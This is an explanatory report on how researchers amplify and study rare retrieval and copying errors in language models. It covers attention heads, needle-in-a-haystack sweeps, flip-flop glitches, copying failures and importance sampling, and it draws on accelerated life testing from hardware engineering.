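# Using context length and needle position to study rare retrieval failures in language models

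## What is a retrieval miss, and why would researchers want more of them?

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. If the prompt contains a fact and ends with a question about it, the model usually answers correctly, but occasionally it makes a mistake, such as answering 4,510 euros when a lease in the prompt sets the deposit at 4,150. A *retrieval miss* is a wrong answer to a question whose answer is in the prompt. A *natural miss* is a retrieval miss on a prompt that nobody designed to cause one.

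Natural misses are rare, but Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that rare, severe failures can become practically significant once a model is in wide use. A service that answers a million such questions a day and misses one in 10,000 gives 100 wrong answers daily. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. If each copied unit of text (a token, explained below) goes wrong with probability ε, a copy of T tokens has no errors with probability roughly (1 − ε)^T. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula to explain why long transcriptions fail. At one error in 10,000 tokens, a copy of 10,000 tokens has only about a 37% chance of being perfect.

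To study why retrieval misses happen, researchers need examples, and ordinary use produces very few. One way to get more is to change the prompt so that the model fails more often. A retrieval miss on a prompt changed for this purpose is an *amplified miss*, and the property that the researcher changes is a *stress variable*. This report deals mainly with two stress variables, prompt length and the position of the fact within the prompt. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach on a simpler task, remembering a single bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, they tested small models on sequences chosen to contain more of the rare hard cases. They also found that larger language models made rare reading errors, which became more likely as the sequence grew.

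### How a model looks something up in its prompt

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Most current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called *attention heads* carry information from one token to another. The 2017 design had eight heads per attention layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

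Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The secret passphrase is 7KQ2M" and the model is about to write the first token of its answer. A single head then goes through these steps:

1. From the vector at the current position, the head computes a *query*, which stands for the kind of information that would be useful here.
2. From the vector of every token it can see, the head computes a *key*, which it will match against the query, and a *value*, which holds the information it would pass on.
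3. The head multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries. The result is that token's *attention score*.
4. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that all the weights are positive and sum to 1.
5. The head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum on.

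The weight on token j is wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sⱼ is the token's score. For three tokens with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the weights round to 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A modest lead in score gives the first token nearly all the weight. But every visible token gets some weight, and because the weights sum to 1, any weight on other text leaves less for the right passage. This effect is called attention dilution.

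The *causal mask* also matters for questions of position. In models that write text from left to right, it lets a head use the current token and earlier ones, but not later ones. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. So when the question comes at the end of the prompt, the model's processing of the fact can't depend on the question.

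Attention by itself also ignores the order of tokens, so the designer has to add information about position. Most open models do this with *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE rotates each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them as well as on their content.

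Only a few heads do the lookup described above. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them *retrieval heads* in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. These heads attend to the requested fact and copy it into the answer. To find them, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. They counted a head as copying a token if the model wrote a token from the hidden sentence while that head's largest attention weight was on the same token in the prompt. A head's *retrieval score* is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. The researchers averaged this score over about 600 trials per model and used a threshold of 0.1 to identify retrieval heads. About 3% to 6% of heads met it.

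The cutoff for counting a head as a retrieval head is a convention. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept it at 0.1 for Llama 3.1 but lowered it to 0.05 for two other model families, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a quicker measure, how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the hidden sentence just as the answer begins, and counted 4% to 9% of heads as retrieval heads in four open models. When Bayram compared that measure with a stricter one based on copying, the two lists overlapped by only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. Which heads count as retrieval heads therefore depends a good deal on how researchers look for them. There is stronger evidence that these heads matter, since both Bayram and Wu and colleagues found that switching them off ruins retrieval, while switching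 off random heads has little or no effect.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The hidden-sentence procedure is a standard test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023. The researcher places a fact, the *needle*, inside a body of unrelated text, the *haystack*, and then asks for the fact. A miniature version in the form that Bayram used might read:

> The coach reached the village after dark, and the innkeeper carried the trunks upstairs. The secret passphrase is 7KQ2M. Rain fell all night, and by morning the mill road was under water. What is the secret passphrase?

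In the real test, the haystack is thousands of tokens of text that Bayram took from public-domain books. The passphrase is a new random string each time, so the model cannot know it from training, and an answer counts as correct only if it contains the exact string. *Compress, Gather, and Recompute* (2025) describes an older, still common version that hides a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays by the investor Paul Graham. Random strings have an advantage for studying misses, because a model that fails to retrieve the sandwich sentence could still guess a plausible thing to do in San Francisco.

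The two stress variables in the test are *context length*, the number of tokens in the whole prompt, and *needle depth*, how far into the prompt the needle sits, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. A sweep runs the test at many combinations of the two. The slides *LLM Context Length Testing* show an early sweep of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths. In long prompts, recall began to decline when the needle was between 10% and 50% depth.

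Newer models often show none of this. *HISA* (2026) reports near-perfect retrieval by DeepSeek-V3.2 at every depth and at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. But a model with a clean grid may still miss sometimes. A grid of 15 lengths and 15 depths, run once, has 225 prompts. If the model gets all of them right, its average miss rate over the grid could still be above 1%.

### What rare failures cost to collect

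That figure comes from a rule of thumb in statistics. If each prompt independently has probability p of producing a miss, the chance of no misses in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after n prompts without a miss. For 225 prompts, the bound is 1.3%. To lower it to one in 10,000, a researcher would need 30,000 prompts without a miss, and would then have no misses to study.

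Collecting misses takes far more prompts than bounding their rate. Suppose a researcher wants 200 misses, so that a cause responsible for a tenth of them appears about 20 times. At a natural miss rate of one in 10,000, the researcher would need about 2 million prompts, compared with 4,000 at a miss rate of 5%.

Researchers run into this problem in practice. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, wanted to know whether extra training had made a model less likely to write a particular security flaw. Two thousand runs typically produced no flaw either before or after the training, which showed only that both rates were below 0.15%. Answering the question took a few hundred thousand runs. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models respond when something unusual goes wrong, needed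 events that occur at a rate of one in 10,000. Running tens of thousands of trials for each condition was impractical, so the researchers staged the failures instead.

The *amplification factor* of a stress variable is the miss rate under stress divided by the natural miss rate. For example, an increase from one in 10,000 to 5% is an amplification factor of 500.

The saving in computation is less than 500-fold if the stress consists of added length, because each longer prompt takes more computation. If ordinary prompts have 1,000 tokens and stressed ones have 8,000, the model reads 2 billion tokens in the first case and 32 million in the second, a saving of about 60-fold. The number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the length, so the saving on those is only about eightfold. Moving the needle to a worse depth adds no tokens, so it keeps the full 500-fold saving.

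The amplification factor is also hard to pin down, because its denominator is the natural miss rate, which takes many prompts to estimate. A researcher who has run 10,000 ordinary prompts without a miss knows only that the natural rate is probably below 0.03%. If the stressed prompts fail 5% of the time, the amplification factor is then at least about 170, and it might be far larger.

### Collecting misses and estimating their rate

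Researchers may want more retrieval misses for two reasons, and a method that suits one may not suit the other. The first is to collect wrong answers that they can sort by type and trace through the attention heads. This mostly requires a high miss rate, as long as the misses are of the kind they want to study. The second is to estimate how often ordinary prompts fail, which requires a way to infer the natural miss rate from the amplified one.

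One such way is *importance sampling*, which Wu and Hilton (2024) applied to small transformers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew inputs from a distribution in which the rare output was more common, then weighted each hit by p(x)/q(x), the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original rate, as long as the new distribution includes every input that can fail.

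Needle depth fits this scheme well. If a tenth of ordinary prompts have the fact near the middle and a researcher draws half of the test prompts from there, each miss near the middle counts for a fifth of a miss (0.1/0.5) and each miss elsewhere counts for 1.8 (0.9/0.5). Context length may not fit at all. If ordinary prompts never exceed 2,000 tokens, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has an original probability of zero, so any miss on it carries no weight. The researcher can then estimate the miss rate on ordinary prompts only by extrapolating, which means fitting a curve to the miss rate at several lengths and assuming it holds for short prompts.

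Extrapolation from amplified failures can work. Reichherzer and colleagues amplified failures by altering the model's output probabilities, leaving the prompt alone, and 37 of their 41 extrapolated rates came within a factor of three of a direct count. But a researcher who examines only amplified failures may study the wrong faults. On one coding task, they counted 21 failures directly, and none of those faulty programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling on the amplified batch gave about 1% of the true rate, while extrapolation gave 1.3 times the direct count.

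The same could happen with long prompts. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) gives an example of a stress that introduces its own cause of failure. Leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on strings that repeat one character, because the surrounding text no longer distinguishes one occurrence from the next. Even a large collection of these failures would reveal little about why a model would make a mistake on a random string, where that difficulty does not arise.

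A wrong answer also doesn't show what caused it. Wu and colleagues saw cases in which the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack. In others, the model made something up while those heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. Both count as retrieval misses. A researcher who has gathered 200 misses from 4,000 long prompts still has to find out whether the same fault causes the model to fail on one ordinary prompt in 10,000.

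## What is known about the rare misses themselves?

The most detailed evidence on rare lookup errors comes from models that do little besides lookup. In their 2023 flip-flop study, Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small transformers to remember a single bit and counted the mistakes, which they named *attention glitches*. Later studies of larger models copying text include some measured error rates, but few come from short, ordinary prompts.

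### A task with one bit to remember

A flip-flop string is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. A write (w) stores the bit that comes after it. An ignore (i) comes with a bit that has no effect. The bit after a read (r) must match the one after the most recent write. A short valid string is:

> w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

The string "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is invalid because the latest write stored a 1. The model receives everything up to and including an r and must predict the next bit. This is in effect a small needle-in-a-haystack test, where the needle is the latest write and the haystack is the ignored bits and the older writes that may hold the wrong value.

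The training strings had 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions and their bits. Each string began with a write and ended with a read. The instructions in between were 10% writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores, in random order. The main model had six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Training it on about 82 million tokens took about ten minutes on one graphics processor, which made thousands of runs possible.

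Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers of one head each can do the task. In their construction, the first layer marks every write and the bit after it. The head in the second layer gives position j a score of c × (m + j/T), where m is 1 for a marked position and 0 for any other, T is the length of the string and c is a large constant. Every marked position scores higher than every unmarked one, and the latest marked position, which holds the bit the model needs, scores highest. The scores of two consecutive writes differ by only 2c/T, so c has to be considerably larger than T for softmax to put nearly all the weight on the later one.

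### Errors on rare strings only

The researchers tested each model on three sets of new strings. The ordinary set came from the same distribution as the training data and contained 26,508 reads. Final models made no errors on it, except in a few runs where a two-layer or badly tuned model had not finished learning the task.

The other two sets contained far more of the strings that are rare in training. In the sparse set, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so a read often came long after the write it depended on. In the dense set, only 10% were ignores, and writes and reads followed one another closely. Transformers made errors on both the sparse set, which had 353,875 reads, and the dense set, which had 345,781.

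The hard cases are rare in ordinary strings. The chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, in the training distribution, compared with 0.99^100, or about 37%, in the sparse set. The ordinary test set probably contained at most one read that far from the last write. A model that got 1% of such reads wrong and made no other mistakes would make fewer than one error in 4 million ordinary reads.

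The researchers observed errors in fully trained models only by amplifying them, and the natural miss rate remains unknown. From the 26,508 correct reads, the 3/n rule gives only an upper bound of about one in 8,800. Testing thousands of models did little to tighten that bound, because all of them saw the same test strings. Unlike long prompts, flip-flop strings have exactly known probabilities, and any valid string can occur in training, so importance sampling could convert the amplified error rates into natural ones.

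The counts also understate how often the lookup failed, because a model that fails to retrieve the stored bit can still output the correct value by chance half the time. When the researchers let the memory hold more than two values, the errors persisted and mostly became more frequent.

### The same training, very different error rates

Liu and colleagues trained the main model 500 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the training strings. Error rates on the rare strings varied widely between runs. They also jumped up and down within a single run, long after performance on ordinary strings had levelled off. In a smaller experiment with five sets of starting parameters and five sets of training strings, both affected the error rates.

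Two models that score perfectly on ordinary prompts can differ greatly on rare ones, so a study of a single model may trace its misses to a fault that another model trained in the same way doesn't have.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design, reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, so it never has to search back through the text. An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors on either rare set in any of 100 runs. The rare strings are therefore not hard in themselves, but they are hard for a transformer because it must find the latest write again at every read.

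### What removed the errors and what only reduced them

Training on the rare strings reduced errors the most. With an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings in the training data, errors fell sharply, and 6 of 25 runs had none. More ordinary data, more training steps and larger networks helped far less. Some of these changes lowered errors on sparse strings but raised them on dense ones, and the number of layers or heads had no consistent effect.

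The researchers then tried to make the lookup itself more reliable without showing the models any rare strings. Most of the 10,625 models come from this search and related comparisons. One method was dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the network's signals during training. Heavy dropout on the vectors that represent the input tokens cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Another was *attention sharpening*, which penalizes heads during training for spreading their weight over many tokens. It cut errors about tenfold. The best models combined several methods but still made some errors.

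At least some glitches occur because an attention head puts almost all its weight on the wrong token. If the only problem were that other tokens drew weight away from the right one, sharpening should have removed every error by forcing each head to concentrate its weight. It did not, and Liu and colleagues found that a sharpened head could concentrate on the wrong write. In one small model with a single head, the head fixed on the first write in the string after a later one had replaced it. This may be because the causal mask makes early tokens visible from more positions during training, so the model learns to rely on them too much.

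### Why the remaining errors were hard to diagnose

The study gives two mathematical arguments for how glitches could arise. One is that attention spreads out over long strings, and the other is that position signals pull attention to the wrong place. It was difficult to match either argument to particular errors in the larger models, for reasons that also apply to language models.

The misses are hard to explain partly because the task has several correct solutions. A head can attend only to the latest write, as in the two-layer construction, or spread its weight over every write that stored the right bit, since the output is the same. The main model had 48 heads, though the task needs only two, and without sharpening, its attention patterns were diffuse and hard to read. In a sharpened six-layer model, the researchers found one head that attended to the latest write, as the ideal solution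 would. In an unsharpened model, it is unclear which head, if any, caused a given miss.

Looking only at attention weights can also make a successful lookup appear faulty. In some cases, the model gave the right answer even though the largest weight was on the wrong token. A head multiplies each value vector by its weight, so a token with a large weight and a short value vector contributes little. For instance, a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.3. When the researchers compared these products instead of the weights alone, the correct token had a larger product than the wrong one.

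The errors didn't cluster at one distance either. For one copy of the main model, the researchers counted the ignores just before each misread bit, and the counts varied widely. This rules out the explanation that the model only uses the last few dozen tokens, because such a model would do no better than guessing on long gaps and would never fail on short ones. The real models answered most long-gap reads correctly and got some short-gap reads wrong.

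### From one bit to language models

To see whether language models make similar errors, Liu and colleagues translated the task into English. Alice turning a light on or off stood for a write, and Bob eating a banana or an apple stood for an ignore. The model then had to complete a sentence about whether the light was on. Errors rose with length in five models, ranging from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Liu and colleagues suggest that glitches account for some of the cases in which a language model contradicts its own prompt, but say testing this was beyond the study's scope.

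Those models are now very old. In June 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked five leading models to reproduce a text exactly (*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. They set Gemini to its lowest reasoning level and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen.

In the first task, the text was a string of 128 to 4,095 symbols that used only two different symbols. Some strings were random, with 95% of the symbols the same. Others came from a rule that repeatedly writes the string twice with a random symbol in between, so that 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In the second task, the model had to rewrite 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements as a Python list. The measurements repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values. All these texts fit easily into the models' context windows.

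Every model failed on a substantial share of the texts. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. A copy counted as correct only if every symbol was right, so the error rate per symbol was much lower than the share of copies that failed. If half the copies of a 3,000-symbol string are perfect and errors are independent, the model makes about one error in 4,300 symbols.

### Matching the context instead of the position

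Wen and colleagues describe two ways a model could copy a string. It could keep track of its position and fetch the 500th symbol when it has written 499, or it could search the source for the last few symbols it wrote and copy whatever comes next. The second method works well as long as each short sequence occurs only once. In the string 01101110, however, 011 is followed by 0 the first time and by 1 the second, so matching three symbols doesn't determine which one to copy.

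The authors suggest that language models use a mixture of the two because position is awkward to use here. RoPE encodes distances, and when a model copies a string of n symbols, the symbol it needs is always about n tokens back, but n changes from prompt to prompt. The authors prove that a one-layer transformer with any position scheme of this kind can't copy every string of up to five symbols, even when there are only two different symbols. Two layers with RoPE can do it, even for much longer strings. As in the flip-flop task, a correct solution exists, but training does not reliably find it.

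They tested the explanation by varying repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols to fill the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%, so that fewer flips left more exact repeats. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all became less accurate as the repeats became more exact, for every block size. Length can't explain the drop because it was fixed, and a person would find the more repetitive strings easier to describe, so the result suggests that the models confuse matching passages.

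There is less evidence from inside a model. The researchers can't inspect the attention heads of GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so they trained a two-layer model with three heads on short strings and looked at where it attended when it failed. The last head gave weight to the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols nearby. Heads in the first layer attended partly to the markers around the string, which would help with position, and partly to tokens at a fixed distance, as a context matcher would. These patterns fit the explanation, but the flip-flop study is a reason for caution in interpreting attention maps, and large models may copy differently from one with three heads.

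A change to the position scheme gives firmer evidence. Wen and colleagues built a variant of RoPE that assigns each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break, so a symbol and its copy share a column however long the string is. They trained two 1.4-billion-parameter language models that differed only in position scheme, then fine-tuned both to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At that length, the model with standard RoPE made 99.6% of its copies perfectly and the model with the variant made 100%. At 4,000 tokens, the scores were 0% and 92%. Position information therefore matters for copying strings longer than those in training. The experiment provides much less evidence about the 0.4% of copies that failed with standard RoPE at familiar lengths, which are closer to natural misses.

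The failures of the five leading models were not natural misses either, because the researchers deliberately chose texts full of repeats, which stressed the models through repetition as well as length. The accurate copies of random strings in *Copying Under Repetition* come closer to ordinary conditions, but the study ran only 50 trials for each length and type of string. Even 50 perfect copies would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 6% per string. Errors on long repeats can be enormous. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a case in which Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters and wrote 79,984.

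### Error rates on more ordinary prompts

A few studies have measured copying errors on prompts without such repetition. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often nine models miscopied a number while solving short word problems. The researchers replaced the original numbers with larger ones in six steps, and checked 100 responses per model at each of the three highest steps. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* measured how many of 100 long decimal numbers, most with 28 digits, a model copied correctly into a program. The table compares some of these results with the flip-flop result, and gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate where no misses were observed.

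| Model and task | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop transformer, ordinary reads (Liu and colleagues) | 0 of 26,508 reads | below 0.011% |
| gpt-oss-120b, list of 100 decimals (*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures*) | 0 of about 20,000 numbers | below 0.015% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same task | about 60 of 20,000 numbers | 0.31% |
| Nine models, word problems, fourth step (*Mathematical Reasoning*) | 0 of 900 responses | below 0.33% |
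| Nine models, word problems, largest numbers | 7 of 900 responses | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, word problems, all three steps | 0 of 300 responses | below 1% |

The word problems come closest to ordinary use, but their numbers are unusually large, and their size alone seems to produce errors. There were no errors at the fourth step, two at the fifth and seven at the sixth. Four of those seven came from Qwen 2.5 7B. A response may copy several numbers, so the error rate per number is lower than the rate per response. The bound for gpt-oss-120b assumes the copied numbers are independent trials, and repeated runs on the same list are weaker evidence than runs on new lists.

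Models with the same average miss rate can also distribute their misses differently. In the decimal task, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B both lost about 0.3% of the numbers, but the small model copied the whole list perfectly in 94.5% of runs and the large one in only 66.5%. So a failed run by the large model typically lost a single number, while a failed run by the small one lost five or six. If misses were independent, a rate of 0.3% would give about 74% perfect runs. The large model is fairly close to that, but the small model's misses are clearly concentrated in a few runs.

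Longer lists caused failures that isolated copying slips can't explain. At a miss rate below 0.015%, gpt-oss-120b should have copied at least 95% of 300-number lists perfectly, but it copied none perfectly and reproduced only 74% of the numbers on average. Across all 11 models, 45% of the runs with 300 numbers contained none of the requested numbers. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures* attributes the partial copies to a limit on output length or a tendency to stop early, and describes the models as losing track of the task in the runs with no requested numbers. Lengthening the lists to collect more copying slips would mostly produce these other failures.

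The number of errors found also depends on how they are counted. Kutomanov had models copy long lists of random words while replacing certain words according to rules. In an earlier analysis of GPT-4o mini's answers, a line-by-line comparison counted apparent errors in many words that should have stayed unchanged. Of these, 74% came after the answer had lost the structure of the source. A model that skips one line can copy everything after it correctly and still appear to make hundreds of errors. Kutomanov therefore aligns the answer with the source before counting, to distinguish losing the place in the list from getting a word wrong.

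### Near-ties in ordinary documents

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers the best clue to what an ordinary copying error looks like inside a language model. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reproduce passages exactly from legal contracts, scientific papers and program code, along with some random keys. Even good models often failed. Kutomanov reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced 56% of the contract passages exactly and GPT-4.1-nano 33%. The model had to find the right clause, copy all of it and stop in the right place, so these figures don't give miss rates for single facts. In the two main errors that Zhang and colleagues distinguish, the model either replaces a token in the passage with a plausible alternative or copies past the end.

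For Qwen3-8B, they also measured how close each choice of token was. Before choosing a token, a model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers took the logit of the next token in the source and subtracted the highest logit among the other tokens. When the model copied correctly, the source token's logit was usually much higher than any other. When it substituted a wrong token, the source token's logit was typically only slightly lower than the wrong token's. When it copied too far, the next source token's logit was slightly higher than that of the token that should have ended the passage.

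Because the errors were near-ties, small corrections could fix many of them. Zhang and colleagues trained an add-on that determines when to copy and slightly raises or lowers the logit of the next source token, without changing the model itself. Across three models and four kinds of text, it produced a relative increase of about 35% in the share of exact copies. Logits are only the end of the computation, so we can't tell from a near-tie whether the attention heads found the right passage. But if ordinary misses are near-ties, a useful stress would be a change to the prompt that slightly weakens the correct token's lead, which should produce more misses of the same kind.

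## When can failures produced under stress stand in for ordinary ones?

Failures under stress can stand in for ordinary ones if the stress makes every cause of failure more frequent by about the same factor. If it multiplies some causes more than others, the collected failures show the causes in the wrong proportions, even when each failure could also happen in ordinary use. Engineers who test hardware have dealt with this problem for decades.

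### Accelerated life testing

Manufacturers can't wait ten years to find out whether a part lasts ten years, so they use accelerated life testing. Engineers run parts at a higher temperature, voltage or humidity than normal so that they fail sooner, then calculate how long the parts would last in normal use. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this works only if the stress produces the same failures as normal use, but faster. The time to failure in normal use is then the time to failure under stress multiplied by a constant, called the acceleration factor.

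The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about 10 months, as long as the faster schedule doesn't change how many loads the bearing survives. Asking a language model a million ordinary questions is a test of this kind. Lengthening the prompt is more like testing a product at a higher temperature, because it changes the conditions in which the model works.

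For heat, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation, which gives the acceleration factor between temperatures T₁ and T₂ as exp[(ΔH/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]. Temperatures are in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the activation energy ΔH depends on the process that destroys the part. NIST calculates that heating a part from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure 133-fold if ΔH is 0.5 electronvolts and 17,597-fold if it is 1.0. If a part could fail through either process and both were equally common at 25°C, the one with the higher activation energy would cause over 99% of failures at 125°C. NIST advises engineers to sort failures by type because each type has its own acceleration factor.

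Stress can also cause failures that never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two levels of current. At the harshest setting, 130°C and 40 milliamps, the diodes degraded in a new way. Engineers who included those data calculated physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

A good fit to the stressed data doesn't rule out such errors. In a related analysis, adding a term to the model improved the fit at high temperatures and currents but made the model predict that the diodes would fail sooner in normal use than under stress. Data from near-normal conditions could expose a bad model, but Escobar and Meeker note that tests rarely yield useful data there. They also quote R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are reasonable but that much larger ones tend to involve "lots of correct but irrelevant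 arithmetic." The figure of 10 comes from experience with hardware and may not apply to language models, but in both cases a large factor leaves more room for one cause of failure to outgrow the others.

### Two real causes and a misleading sample

Suppose a model has a natural miss rate of one in 10,000, with 80% of the misses coming from cause A and 20% from cause B. A researcher changes the prompts so that misses from A double and misses from B increase 500-fold. The table shows the expected misses per 10,000 prompts. For the middle row, assume that half the stress multiplies the misses from each cause by the square root of that cause's full factor.

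| Stress | Misses from A | Misses from B | Total | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Half | 1.1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 80% |
| Full | 1.6 | 100 | 101.6 | 98% |

The overall amplification factor is about 100, but the stress also changes the mix of causes. Only about 3 of 200 amplified misses would come from A, compared with 160 of 200 natural ones. A researcher who checked only for new kinds of failure would not notice this change, because every miss in the sample is of a kind that occurs in ordinary use.

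The distortion would matter when the researcher tried to fix the model. Eliminating B would remove 98% of amplified misses but only 20% of natural ones. Eliminating A would remove 80% of natural misses but hardly change the amplified rate, so the researcher might discard the better fix.

Extrapolation would also give the wrong natural rate. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the totals at half and full stress gives an estimate of 0.31 in 10,000 (5.6²/101.6), less than a third of the true rate. B accounts for most of both totals, so the line mostly follows B and misses most of A's contribution.

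If the researcher could tell the causes apart and knew both factors, they could divide each cause's miss rate under stress by its factor and add the results, which gives 1.6/2 + 100/500 = 1 miss per 10,000. But measuring the factor for A requires a count of natural misses from A, which the stress was supposed to make unnecessary. The estimated factor would also be imprecise, because its relative error is about 1/√n for n natural misses, or about 58% for 3 misses.

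Sorting misses by type at several levels of stress can reveal whether the mix of failures changes with stress. In this example, B's share of misses rises from 80% at half stress to 98% at full stress. Testing only at high stress could hide the change, since B's share is already 94% at three-quarters of full stress.

### Finding a fault or predicting its rate

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Escobar and Meeker distinguish quantitative tests, which predict lifetimes, from qualitative tests, which look for weaknesses in a design. In a qualitative test, engineers push a few units until they fail, find the root cause of each failure and ask whether it could happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which engineers skipped this last question and made a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred outside the test.

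*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes this search for root causes as widely accepted. Some engineers have also proposed using such tests to demonstrate that a product is reliable, but their proposal concerns products with one identified, dominant failure mechanism.

A retrieval failure on a long prompt can reveal a real fault, but it doesn't show how often that fault occurs on ordinary prompts. Estimating that requires a separate method.

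### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which weights each miss by p(x)/q(x), doesn't require a separate factor for each cause, because it corrects for how often the researcher chose each prompt. If f(x) is 1 when the model misses on prompt x and 0 otherwise, the natural miss rate (left) equals the weighted average over test prompts (right):

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

If the researcher sampled prompts that trigger cause B at 500 times their natural rate, each miss on those prompts counts as 1/500 of a miss, whatever caused it.

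Failures produced under stress can stand in for ordinary ones if the researcher creates the stress by choosing some ordinary prompts more often, but not if the researcher pads short prompts to a length that nobody uses. Even a million failures on the padded prompts would give an estimate of zero for the ordinary failure rate, because the test never included the short prompts on which ordinary failures happen.

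The weights are also hard to calculate for real documents. Unlike a flip-flop string, a particular lease and question have no known probability, so in practice a researcher would have to reweight by a single property, such as needle depth. This reweighting is valid only if test prompts at a given depth have the same miss rate as ordinary prompts at that depth. A random passphrase in an old novel may be easier or harder to retrieve than the deposit amount in a lease, even at the same depth.

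Over-sampling long prompts also does little to measure misses on short ones. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts are long and have a miss rate of 0.5%, while the other 99% are short and have a miss rate of one in 20,000. Each group then accounts for about half of natural misses, and the overall rate is about one in 10,000. A researcher runs 10,000 prompts from each group and weights each miss by its group's share of ordinary prompts divided by its share of the test. The long prompts produce about 50 misses, each with a weight of 0.02 (0.01/0.5). The short prompts produce half a miss on average, with a weight of 1.98 per miss (0.99/0.5). There is about a 60% chance that no short prompt misses, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. A single short-prompt miss would raise it to about 1.5 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average, but almost any single run will be off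 by about half the true rate or more.

### Testing the estimates against known rates

Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating the rates of rare outputs on models small enough that they could check the estimates. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and random inputs of 21 to 34 tokens from eight distributions, including English words, Python code and hexadecimal digits. A rare event occurred when a particular target token was the model's top prediction for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and distribution to find the true rates, then selected up to 256 targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 samples, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce a given target even once.

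They compared four methods:

- **ITGIS**, a form of importance sampling, calculates which input tokens tend to raise the target's logit and draws them more often. It treats each position in the input separately.
- **MHIS**, also a form of importance sampling, changes one token at a time and favors inputs with a higher target logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work together.
- **QLD** collects the vectors from which the model computes its logits and splits each into two parts. It then combines parts from different inputs, turning 65,000 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
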